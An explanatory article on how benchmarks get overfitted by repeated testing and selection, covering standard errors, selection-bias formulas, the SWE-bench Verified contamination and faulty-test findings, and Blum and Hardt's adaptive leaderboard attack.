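# Overfitting a Benchmark by Repeated Testing and Selection

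## How can a benchmark be overfitted if no model was trained on it?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. A typical benchmark has a few hundred to a few thousand questions, and a system's score is the share it answers correctly. Overfitting a benchmark means getting better at its particular questions without getting equally better at others of the same kind. Training a model on the questions is the obvious way to do this, but developers can also overfit a benchmark without training on it, by testing many versions of a system on the same questions and keeping the one that scores highest.

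Machine learning developers have long guarded against overfitting by splitting their data. They fit a model to a training set, compare versions of it on a validation set, and report a final score on a test set not used in the first two steps. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, trace what may be the first such split to a collection of 1,800 characters, handwritten by 50 people, that Bill Highleyman and a colleague at Bell Labs scanned around 1959. Woody Bledsoe, working with the same data at Sandia Labs, built a character recogniser using the characters from 40 of the writers and kept those from the other 10 to test it.

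Later textbooks advised keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end, but according to Hardt and Recht, popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because the field broke its own statistical rule and still made progress.

### A score is an estimate

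Hardly anyone cares how a system does on 500 particular questions. They stand in for a much larger pool, and the quantity of interest is the true score: the average that the system would get on unlimited new questions drawn the same way. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this precise by treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population". The test score then estimates the true score, with an error that depends on which questions happened to come up. If a system answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error (roughly, the typical size of the miss) is

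$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 500 questions and 70% accuracy, this gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 500} \approx 0.0205$, or about 2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the true score could plausibly lie between 66% and 74%. Halving that uncertainty takes four times as many questions. The formula underestimates the standard error when questions come in related groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times what the formula gives.

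Language models add another source of error because the same model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the chance selection of questions for the benchmark. Repeated runs average away the prediction noise, but they can't reduce or reveal the data noise because every run uses the same questions. If a version happens to suit these 500 questions unusually well, it will score high again when a team reruns it as a check, which can falsely reassure the team.

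### Fitting by choosing

Overfitting in the classical sense happens inside one model. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers match the training examples, and a model with enough parameters can match them by memorising. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained image classifiers directly on their own test images, and every one scored exactly 100% on them. Testing a model on questions kept out of training quickly exposes this kind of overfitting, because memorised answers don't help with new questions.

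Even when no model is trained on the test set, the development process as a whole can fit it, because the team uses test results to choose what to keep. These choices take the place of the parameters adjusted in training. Hardt and Recht recount that Richard Duda and Peter Hart named this problem "training on the testing data" in their 1973 textbook. They described a long series of refinements guided by the results of repeated tests, a less obvious mistake than the crude one of "testing on the training data".

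A team might build a question-answering system on a language model whose training data contained none of a benchmark's 500 questions. Without looking at the questions, the team might then submit 200 versions of the system over six months and get back one score for each.

Version 1 answers 350 of the 500 questions correctly, or 70%. Someone then rewrites the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each question. Version 2, with the rewritten prompt, gets 347, so the team drops the rewrite. Version 3, with another prompt, gets 356, and the team keeps that prompt. Chance can easily produce a difference of six questions, so the new prompt may be no better in general. Its phrasing may happen to help with a handful of these questions. But it is now part of the system, and the 197 later versions inherit it.

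Next the team trains the model further on its own data, which again contains no test questions. It tries 20 combinations of hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that developers fix before training, and keeps the combination with the best benchmark score. The winning run saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model made at intervals during training. The team picks the checkpoint that gets 368 questions right, over the ones just before and after it, which get 361 and 363. It uses benchmark scores in the same way to choose the search tool, the number of retries and the random seed that sets the model's starting point, and version 200 gets 390 questions right, or 78%.

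No test question entered a training set, but the results of a couple of hundred comparisons shaped the system, and each comparison depended partly on which 500 questions the benchmark happens to contain. With a different 500 from the same source, the team would probably have kept another prompt and another checkpoint. This dependence invalidates the usual error bars. A test score is a good estimate of the true score as long as the system does not depend on the test set, and Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* that practitioners undermine this condition when they select models and tune hyperparameters by test score. Allouah and Duchi (2026) note in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that the problem persists even when the test set is hidden and the model never sees its examples during training, because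 the scores alone are enough to make the model depend on the questions.

Real researchers work like the imagined team. For several well-known benchmarks, the organisers withhold the test answers, so researchers use the validation set both to choose a version and to report its score. Fregonara and colleagues went through published code and found that the official example for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, scores the model on this set after every pass through the training data and keeps the best checkpoint. The developers of the language model RoBERTa did the same and reported their results on that set. In the code for three image models, the print statements label the validation set "test".

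Choosing by test score is a much weaker way to fit a test set than training on it. When Fregonara and colleagues picked the best of 30 random configurations on the test set instead of a validation set, the score rose by less than 2 points in 39 of 40 pairings of model and dataset. Some of the team's eight-point gain is also presumably real, since a prompt that scores higher is often a better prompt.

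### Two gaps

Suppose the team deploys version 200 and finds it barely more useful than version 1. To find out why, the team tests both versions on 500 new questions that the benchmark's makers collected using the original procedure, and on a sample of its customers' questions.

| Percent correct | Version 1 | Version 200 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused test set | 70 | 78 | 8 |
| Fresh test set | 70 | 74 | 4 |
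| Customers' questions | 60 | 61 | 1 |

The reuse gap is a system's score on the reused test set minus its score on a fresh test set of the same kind. For version 200 it is 78 − 74 = 4 points. These points don't reflect any ability, because they arose when the team's choices happened to suit the original 500 questions. The transfer gap is the gain on the benchmark's own kind of question minus the gain on the wider task it stands for, here 4 − 1 = 3 points. These 3 points reflect a real improvement, since version 200 will also answer new benchmark-style questions better than version 1, but they don't help the customers, who benefit from only 1 of the 8 points gained on the leaderboard.

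Measuring a reuse gap requires new questions of the same kind and difficulty, because harder questions would lower the scores even of a system that nobody had overfitted. It also requires many questions. The difference between scores of 78% and 74% on separate sets of 500 questions has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the 4-point gap in the table is only about one and a half standard errors and could plausibly be due to chance. Researchers can get better estimates by studying many systems at once. Roelofs and colleagues used competitions on the platform Kaggle, which shuffles each test set and splits it into a public part, whose scores contestants see throughout, and a private part that decides the winner. The difference between a submission's two scores approximates the reuse gap without requiring new questions.

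None of this can detect a transfer gap. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the third in a series of puzzle benchmarks, describes how developers can defeat even a private test set if its puzzles resemble the public ones too closely. They train a model on perhaps millions of machine-made puzzles, until the training data includes something close to any puzzle the test might contain. Such a model would do well on fresh puzzles of the same kind, so its reuse gap would be near zero, but its score would still be a poor guide to how it handles unfamiliar problems.

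Evidence on transfer has to come from outside the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, has 500 software problems from real open-source Python projects, and an AI system has to solve each one by writing a code change that passes the project's automated tests. Brand and Denain, in a review for the research group Epoch AI, describe it as limited to simple bug fixes in familiar repositories, so a high score need not mean that a system is good at software work in general. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects whether they would accept changes that had passed the tests into the actual code. Adding more SWE-bench-style problems and automated tests could not have answered that question.

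### Contamination and faulty answer keys

SWE-bench Verified is also the best-known recent case of a benchmark becoming unreliable, though for other reasons. OpenAI, which helped create it in 2024, announced on February 23, 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two findings as the reasons.

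One was contamination, meaning that test questions or answers were in a model's training data. The problems and their solutions are public, and models train on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem, using different approaches to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix, or word-for-word details of the problem statement, for some tasks.

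The other was a faulty answer key. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. In 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, the tests or the problem description had serious faults. Some tests failed correct solutions because they required details missing from the description, such as a particular function name. The faulty problems make up 16% of the whole benchmark, before counting any among the 362 problems outside the audit. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%.

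The two faults push scores in opposite directions. Faulty tests lower the score of a system that solves the problems without having seen the solutions, but a system that has seen them can still pass those tests. In one case, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the problem statement did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows the model recalling that parameter from a later version of the software.

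Neither finding measures how much selection had inflated anyone's score. Even a company that tested one version once could have had a contaminated model, and the tests would have wrongly failed its correct solutions just as often. Contamination and selection both produce a drop on fresh questions, so a gap between old and new questions doesn't show which one caused it. To find out, someone has to check what the model has memorized or what its training data contained. Faulty answer keys may produce no gap, because new questions written by the same procedure would tend to have the same faults, and only an audit like OpenAI's will find them. A replacement benchmark may also have faults. OpenAI recommended one called SWE-bench Pro, and NeuronFeed reported that OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30% of the 731 tasks in its public portion.

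### Attempts fixed in advance, and attempts that follow the scores

With contamination and bad answer keys set aside, it matters a good deal how the team produced its 200 versions. The team could have written down all 200 on the first day, tested every one, and kept the best. The benchmark would then influence only the final pick, since the list of candidates would have been the same whatever the questions were. Fregonara and colleagues ran their experiments this way, drawing 30 configurations at random so that none depended on how another had scored. The small effects they found are evidence only about this kind of search, and they say that tuning that builds on earlier results could overfit more.

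Or the team could look at each score before deciding what to try next. Version 47 then exists only because version 46 did well, and with other test questions the team might never have thought of it. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes this problem in machine-learning competitions, where teams submit repeatedly against one fixed set of held-out data. It calls the general problem the "garden of the forking paths", a phrase from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken. In the worst case, choosing each test based on earlier scores can mislead a team far more than fixing the list in advance, even with the same number of tests. Most real development mixes the two. The imagined team chose its 20 hyperparameter settings in advance but rewrote its prompt in response to each score.

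## How much does choosing the best of many attempts inflate a score?

If the imagined team had written down all its versions on the first day, tested each one and kept the best, it could fairly easily calculate how much this inflated the score. The inflation depends on the number of versions, how much they differ, and the size of the test set.

### Equally good versions

In the simplest case, every version has the same true score, say 70%. On 500 questions the standard error is 2.05 points, so some versions will score 68% and others 72% because of which questions the benchmark contains. The version the team keeps also has a true score of 70%, but its test score is probably well above that, because the team chose it for scoring highest. This upward error is called selection bias. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses the same problem for people who rank options such as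 investments by estimated value and are then disappointed by the one they pick.

Suppose the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). Each version's score is then $\mu + \sigma Z_i$, where $\mu$ is the true score, $\sigma$ is the standard error and $Z_i$ is a draw from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected best score among $N$ versions is

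$$E[\text{best score}] = \mu + \sigma\, m_N, \qquad m_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, N \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{N-1}\, dz$$

Here $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that one draw falls below $z$. The selection bias is therefore $m_N$ standard errors. Evaluating the integral numerically gives 1.54 for 10 versions, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. On the 500-question benchmark, the best of 100 equally good versions will score about 75% on average.

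The bias grows slowly with the number of versions tested. The chance that one draw exceeds a high value $t$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-t^2/2}$, so the highest of $N$ draws tends to lie near the point where $N e^{-t^2/2} = 1$, which is $t = \sqrt{2 \ln N}$. This formula is a bit too high for realistic numbers of versions (it gives 3.72 for 1,000), but it describes the growth correctly. Going from 10 versions to 1,000 roughly doubles the inflation, and going from 1,000 to a million increases it by only about half.

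The bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. Choosing the best of 100 versions inflates the score by 5.1 points with 500 questions, but by only 1.6 points with 5,000. Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, saw the expected decline when they tuned models by random search on four datasets, using validation sets of 100 to 10,000 examples.

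### Versions that get the same questions right

Independent errors are unrealistic for versions of a single system, which mostly get the same questions right. If the benchmark happens to contain more easy questions than usual, all the scores go up together, and this doesn't favour any version over another. Selection can exploit only the part of the error that differs between versions. If the errors of any two versions have correlation $\rho$, that part has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$, and the bias becomes

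$$\sigma \sqrt{1-\rho}\; m_N$$

A correlation of 0.8 multiplies the bias by $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45. At that correlation, if two versions each score 70%, one would be right and the other wrong on about 42 of the 500 questions, compared with about 210 if their errors were independent.

| Versions tested | Expected maximum ($m_N$) | Inflation, independent errors | Inflation, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
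| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.1 points | 2.3 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.6 points | 3.0 points |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 10.0 points | 4.5 points |

The shared part of the error still makes the winner's score uncertain, but it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. Similarity between models is also one proposed explanation for why some old benchmarks have remained reliable.

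### How much of the winner's lead is real

Versions usually differ in skill as well, so the top scorer is likely to be partly better and partly lucky. Suppose that the versions' true scores also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation $\tau$, and let $\sigma$ now stand only for the noise that differs between versions. With 500 questions and a correlation of 0.8, $\sigma$ is 0.92 points. On average, the real fraction of the winner's lead over the average version is

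$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

which is the variance in skill divided by the total variance in scores. The rest of the lead is luck and will vanish on a fresh test set. For the best of 100 versions, this gives:

| Spread of true scores ($\tau$) | Winner's average lead | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.3 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 points | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 1 point | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
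| 3 points | 7.9 | 7.2 | 0.7 |

Choosing the best attempt inflates a score most when a team searches over many versions that hardly differ, such as hundreds of rewordings of the same prompt. When true scores have a spread of only half a point, testing 1,000 versions instead of 10 will raise the best score by another 1.8 points, but only 0.4 points of that gain are real improvement. The inflation is much smaller when a team compares a few very different designs.

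Smith and Winkler examined a choice among three options whose estimates all have the same standard error. If the options are equally good, the chosen option's true value is on average 0.85 standard errors below its estimate. If the true values are spaced one standard error apart, the average shortfall is 0.54 standard errors, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At a spacing of three standard errors, the shortfall drops to 0.07 and the best option is chosen 98% of the time. These figures come from a correction Smith and Winkler published in 2007, after a reader told them about an error in their simulation. The original paper gave a shortfall of 0.22 for a spacing of one standard error, so the bias shrinks more slowly as the spacing grows than they first reported.

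The same fraction lets a team correct its winner's score. Suppose the scores of 100 versions have a variance of about 1.84 (a standard deviation of 1.36 points). Noise accounts for 0.84 of that (the square of 0.92) and skill for the other 1.0, so about 54% of any lead is real. A winner that scored 3.4 points above the average version should keep a lead of about 1.8 points on fresh questions. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage, because it pulls each estimate towards the average, and Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian form of it as the remedy for the optimizer's curse. The team has to estimate the noise variance, which it can do from question-by-question results. The correction also relies on the normal model, so if 99 of the versions are trivial variations and one contains a real breakthrough, it will discount the breakthrough far too heavily.

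### Luck with questions, runs and seeds

A team can introduce selection bias without changing anything between runs. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly on every run, a team that runs it ten times on 500 questions and reports the best run will report about 73% on average. Averaging the runs removes this kind of luck, but the score can still be too high or too low because of which questions were chosen.

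Random seeds are a more complicated case, because different seeds produce different models, and some of these are slightly better even on new questions. A company that deploys the winning model keeps that improvement. But a researcher who claims that a new training method beats an old one shouldn't count it, because anyone who retrains with another seed will probably lose it. A fair comparison uses each method's average score over several seeds.

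Choosing the best of many attempts can inflate a score substantially if there are enough attempts. Fregonara and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which David Picard tried up to 10,000 random seeds on the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The scores varied little overall, but Picard easily found outlier seeds that did significantly better or worse than the rest.

### Tuning 36,000 models on the test set

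The formulas don't determine how similar real versions are. The most direct measurements come from experiments that Fregonara and colleagues published in October 2026. They used five benchmarks. MNIST-1D is a simplified digit-recognition task, and CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs. The other three are language tasks from a collection called GLUE. In these, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC) or whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

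They tested eight models on each benchmark and repeated the search 30 times per model. Each time, they drew a new training set at random and split the leftover examples into equal validation and test halves. They then trained the model with 30 random hyperparameter configurations, each including a random seed, and picked the trained model with the best validation score and the one with the best test score. They measured how much higher the test-picked model scored on the test half than the validation-picked model. In total, they trained 36,000 models and used about 8,000 hours of GPU time.

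The two halves in this design are random and equal in size, so the validation-picked and test-picked winners have the same true score on average. The validation-picked winner's score on the test half is an unbiased estimate of its true score. If the test-picked winner scores higher on that half on average, the whole difference is therefore inflation from selection bias.

The next table compares their results with the formula for 30 equally good versions with independent errors, for which $m_N$ is 2.04.

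| Benchmark | Test examples (about) | Formula, independent errors | Measured average | Range over eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 3.7 points | 1.1 points | 0.7–1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.47 points | 0.12 points | 0.08–0.18 |
| RTE | 509 | 4.2 points | 1.8 points | 1.3–2.8 |
| MRPC | 750 | 2.7 points | 1.3 points | 1.0–1.6 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 1.8 points | 0.6 points | 0.2–0.9 |

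The measured inflation is about a quarter to a half of what the formula gives for independent errors. A correlation of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 between configurations would be enough to explain this, although real differences in skill also reduce the bias. Often one configuration was the best on both halves. The test-picked winner had no advantage in 48% of the CIFAR-10 searches, nearly always because both rules had picked the same configuration. The figure for MRPC was only 13%.

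Fregonara and colleagues also checked whether the gain on CIFAR-10 carried over to new images. They tested the winners on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 images that other researchers had collected to replicate the original benchmark. The validation-picked winners averaged 86.16% there and the test-picked winners 86.12%, so the advantage had disappeared. Picking winners by their CIFAR-10.1 scores instead gave 86.55%, an inflation of about 0.4 points. This is more than three times the inflation on the original test images, and about what the formula predicts for a smaller, harder set.

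Fregonara and colleagues estimated how much each hyperparameter contributed to the inflation. The learning rate contributed the most on every benchmark, at 24–32%, while the seed accounted for 16–28%, depending on the benchmark. They also repeated the experiment for one MNIST-1D model with 100 configurations and 10,000 test examples, and the inflation was still small relative to the variation between runs.

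For 35 of the 40 pairings of model and benchmark, the average inflation was smaller than one standard deviation of the model's score across runs. This comparison makes the inflation look slightly less serious than it is, because selection bias always pushes scores up, while run-to-run variation can raise or lower them and averages out over many papers.

### Why the rankings barely changed

Fregonara and colleagues are more interested in rankings than in absolute scores, since most people use a benchmark to decide which model is better. When they tuned all eight models on the test set, the order stayed the same on MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10 and RTE. On MRPC and CoLA, one pair of adjacent models swapped places on each, but those pairs had been only 0.30 and 0.14 points apart, well within the run-to-run variation. The top model never changed. They conclude that test-tuned results can be meaningfully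 compared with one another. They suggest that researchers who tune on the test set say so, but stress that they don't want to normalize tuning on it.

The rankings held because tuning on the test set raised every model's score by a similar amount. When Fregonara and colleagues used the test-tuned score for only one model at a time and kept the validation-tuned scores for the others, 18 of the 40 models overtook at least one competitor. When they tuned all the models on the test set, only 2 did.

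The reassuring result depends on all competitors trying about the same number of versions, and on public leaderboards they often don't. With a correlation of 0.8 on the 500-question benchmark, a developer who picks the best of 1,000 equally good versions will beat an equally good rival who picks the best of 10 by about 1.6 points on average. Private testing of many variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, raises the same concern.

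Even with equal effort, some methods gain more than others. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) warned that biased testing favours the methods most prone to this kind of overfitting, and concluded that comparisons are unreliable even if every method is tested with the same biased procedure. The newer data offer some support for this. On RTE, the bonus was 2.8 points for one model and 1.3 for another. This difference didn't affect the ranking because the model with the largest bonus was in last place, almost 6 points behind the next. Among closely matched models, a 1.5-point difference in the bonus could easily decide the winner.

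The experiments also cover only small random searches, and the largest language model had 142 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The results are good evidence about ordinary hyperparameter tuning in academic papers, but much weaker evidence about a company that tries thousands of prompts and harnesses (the code around a model that manages its prompts, tools and memory).

### When the search picks a worse system

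Selecting the best of many attempts can produce a misleading score. Cawley and Talbot showed that it can also leave a team with a worse system than a smaller search would have produced.

One study compared two forms of a standard classifier on 13 datasets. The simple form used one sensitivity setting for all the input features, and the flexible form used a separate setting for each. The flexible form can reproduce the simple one exactly, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. After tuning, the flexible form had the better average tuning score on 11 of the 13 datasets, but its test error was significantly lower on only one. On a heart-disease dataset with 170 training examples, switching from the simple form to the flexible one improved the tuning score from 42.6 to 37.0 (lower is better) but raised the test error from 16.7% to 22.8%. The extra settings gave the tuning process more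 ways to fit the quirks of a small sample.

In another experiment, Cawley and Talbot generated 1,000 small artificial datasets so that they could calculate the true error at every step of tuning. On average, the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, even as the tuning score kept improving. The normal model above doesn't predict this rise. In that model, a longer search never makes the winner worse on average, although in any single search a worse version with a lucky score can replace a better one. Cawley and Talbot's tuning procedure used earlier scores to choose each new setting, so it could keep moving toward settings that improved the tuning score but not the true error.

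To find out how often tuning does harm in practice, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed tuning records from seven large published studies. They define overtuning by looking back over every configuration that held first place at some point in a search. If $\lambda^*_t$ is the leader after $t$ configurations, then

$$\text{overtuning}_t = \text{error}(\lambda^*_t) - \min_{t' \le t}\, \text{error}(\lambda^*_{t'})$$

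where "error" is the error on new data. Overtuning is zero if the current leader is at least as good as every earlier one. A score can be badly inflated without any overtuning, since inflation does no harm to the choice if the best configuration still comes first.

Schneider and colleagues compare searches by dividing this loss by the largest improvement over the starting configuration that any leader had achieved. A value of 0.1 means that the search lost a tenth of its progress, and a value above 1 means that it ended with a worse configuration than it started with. They found no overtuning in about 60% of searches. About 30% lost more than a tenth of their progress, and about 10% ended up worse than the starting point. These shares exclude the 38.5% of searches in which tuning hardly improved anything, because the ratio is unstable when the improvement is so small.

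The amount of overtuning varied widely between the studies. One showed almost none, while two others had it in more than half of their searches. In an analysis of 14,400 random searches, Schneider and colleagues found that having 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut the odds of overtuning by almost half. Repeated cross-validation, which averages each configuration's score over many splits of the data, cut the odds by almost 40% compared with a single validation set. The odds were five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, as for a simple linear model. Longer searches also raised the odds, though the effect levelled off. These results fit Cawley and Talbot's account, in which the danger comes from noisy scores and flexible models.

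### One test-tuned entry on a public leaderboard

Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026), in *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, tested how well a single entry tuned on the test set could do on real leaderboards. They studied 22 leaderboards run by Therapeutics Data Commons, which rank models that predict how the body absorbs and processes a drug and whether it is toxic. The test sets are public, so contestants can tune their models on them.

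The researchers built two sets of models with the same learning method. For one set, they chose the input features and hyperparameters by cross-validation on the training data. For the other, they deliberately used the test data. The cross-validated models reached the top three on 2 of the 22 leaderboards, while the test-tuned models reached the top three on 10 and came first on five of those.

| Leaderboard | Honest score | Honest rank | Test-tuned score | Test-tuned rank |
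|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver injury | 0.860 | 16 | 0.942 | 2 |
| Mutagenicity (Ames test) | 0.842 | 10 | 0.872 | 1 |
| Clearance by liver microsomes | 0.554 | 14 | 0.631 | 1 |
| Oral bioavailability | 0.674 | 21 | 0.715 | 21 |

Some of these gains are much larger than those Fregonara and colleagues measured. The scoring metrics differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but Koleiev and colleagues also searched much more extensively. They chose among more than 20 groups of chemical features, adding one group at a time based on the results, and then used an optimiser that learns from earlier scores. Their models also competed mostly against entries without the same advantage, and Fregonara and colleagues had found rankings to be fragile in that situation.

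Two real entries had accidentally benefited from test data. Both came from the same developer, whose code called the wrong function before tuning and reshuffled all the data, putting some test molecules in the validation set. When Koleiev and colleagues fixed the error and re-evaluated the models, one fell from first place to third and the other from second to eighth.

On 4 of the 22 leaderboards, the models tuned on the test set scored slightly worse than those that weren't. MapLight, a model that uses the same set of chemical features for every task, was in the top three on 17 leaderboards, far more than the test-tuned models. Koleiev and colleagues closely reproduced most of MapLight's scores, and they think its consistent success probably reflects a good choice of features.

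## What changes when earlier scores shape the next attempt?

The formulas for the best of many attempts assumed that the team settled its list of versions before seeing any scores. In adaptive reuse, each score can influence what the team tries next. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, model this by making version $t$ a function of all the earlier versions and their scores:

$$f_t = \mathcal{A}(f_1, s_1, \ldots, f_{t-1}, s_{t-1})$$

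Here $f_t$ is the $t$-th version, $s_t$ is its score on the test set, and $\mathcal{A}$ is whatever determines the team's next step after any history of results. The model places no limits on $\mathcal{A}$, so it covers careful engineers, automated searches and deliberate cheats. A list of versions fixed in advance is the special case in which the scores don't affect the next version.

### Where the usual guarantee breaks

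For a fixed list, two standard facts limit how wrong the scores can be. The first is Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that an average of independent results lands far from its expected value. If a team chose a version before anyone drew the $n$ test questions, and its true score is $\mu$, then

$$P(|s - \mu| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

The second is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. With $k$ versions, the chance that any score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is therefore at most $2k e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. Setting this equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

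$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

which grows like $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. On 4,000 questions, with a failure probability of 5%, the error is at most 2.1 points for a single version, 3.5 points for 400 versions and 4.7 points for a million. The guarantee covers all the scores at once, so it still holds for whichever version the team picks at the end.

Adaptive reuse invalidates the use of Hoeffding's inequality on each version, but not the union bound, which works for any events, however closely related. Hoeffding's inequality requires a version's results on the test questions to be independent draws whose expected value is its true score. This holds if the team chose the version without any information about these questions. But if the team chose it because of earlier scores on the same questions, it will tend to do better on them than on new questions. In the extreme case,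 suppose someone has worked out the answers to all 4,000 yes/no questions in a test and submits them as a lookup table that guesses on anything new. It scores 100%, but its true score is 50%. If the inequality applied, the chance of such an error would be at most $2e^{-2000}$, but here the error is certain.

### Climbing a leaderboard of coin flips

Blum and Hardt showed how quickly an attacker can exploit this without seeing a single answer. Suppose that a benchmark has 4,000 yes/no questions and that its makers decided every correct answer by flipping a coin. There is nothing to learn, so every system has a true score of 50%. The attacker has no training data and can only submit lists of 4,000 answers and read the scores. A slightly strengthened version of their attack goes like this:

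1. Submit 400 lists of random answers.
2. Whenever a list scores below 50%, reverse all its answers. This turns a score of 49% into 51%.
3. For each question, take the majority answer across the 400 lists, and submit the result.

The best of the 400 random lists will score about 52%. The majority vote will score about 60%, but 50% on new coin flips.

The vote does so well because it combines a tiny advantage from every list. The standard error on 4,000 questions is 0.79 percentage points, and a random list's score differs from 50% by 0.63 points on average. After step 2, all these deviations are above 50%, so the average list is right on 50.63% of the questions, or about 25 more than half. The expected number of correct votes on any one question is therefore about 202.5 out of 400. This number has a standard deviation of 10 across questions, so its average is a quarter of a standard deviation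 above a tie. Under a normal approximation, the majority is right on about 60% of the questions.

More generally, each list contributes an advantage proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and $k$ lists contribute $k$ times as much. The random variation in the votes grows only like $\sqrt{k}$. Dividing one by the other leaves $\sqrt{k/n}$, and for small values the attack's bias works out to

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

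Picking the best list uses the information in only one of the 400 scores, so the resulting bias grows much more slowly.

Plain hill-climbing also works on these coin flips. An attacker can change one answer per submission and keep the change if the score goes up. Each submission reveals one correct answer, and about half of the changes correct a wrong one.

| Submissions | Best random list | One answer changed at a time | Majority vote |
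|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 51.3% | 55.0% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 100% | 78.8% |

Changing one answer at a time only works if the leaderboard shows exact scores, since one question out of 4,000 is worth 0.025 percentage points. Voting needs much less precision. Blum and Hardt's theorem holds even if each reported score is off by up to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1.6 percentage points here. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which is far more precise than the theorem requires.

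Blum and Hardt's published attack discards the lists that score below 50% instead of reversing them. This wastes half of the submissions, so 400 lists produce a score of about 57%. They simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public leaderboard. The score on those 4,000 rose steadily with the number of submissions, while the score on the other 8,000 stayed near 50%. The attacker doesn't need to know which labels count. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) improved the attack by giving more weight to lists whose scores were further from chance. With 400 submissions, this would produce a score of about 62%.

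The 400 random lists could all have been fixed in advance, so the guarantee holds for them, and very likely none is off by more than 3.5 points. Only the 401st submission depends on earlier scores, and it is off by 10 points.

### Counting bits instead of tests

The attacker used each score to decide one thing, which was whether to reverse a list. That makes 400 yes/no decisions, so the final submission is one of at most $2^{400}$ possible votes. Given the random lists, the attacker could in principle have written out all of these votes before anyone flipped the coins. The union bound applies to any such collection, however large. If the test results can lead a team to at most $2^B$ different final systems, then with probability $1-\delta$ the error in the chosen system's score is at most

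$$\sqrt{\frac{B \ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

which is roughly $\sqrt{B/n}$. In other words, it is enough that someone who knew how the team works could describe its final system in $B$ bits. For $B = 400$ and $n = 4{,}000$, the limit is 18.7 points (again with a 5% failure probability). The attack reaches 10, so the bound can't be improved by much in general.

Hardt and Recht use the same idea to bound how much any adaptive strategy can overfit. They represent the team's possible histories as a tree. The first version is the root, and each of the $n+1$ possible scores leads to the version the team would try next. After $k$ tests there are at most $(n+1)^k$ endpoints. The tree depends on how the team reacts to scores but not on which questions the benchmark contains, so the union bound covers every version in it. The resulting error bound is of order $\sqrt{k \log(n+1)/n}$, only slightly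 larger than the error the voting attack achieves.

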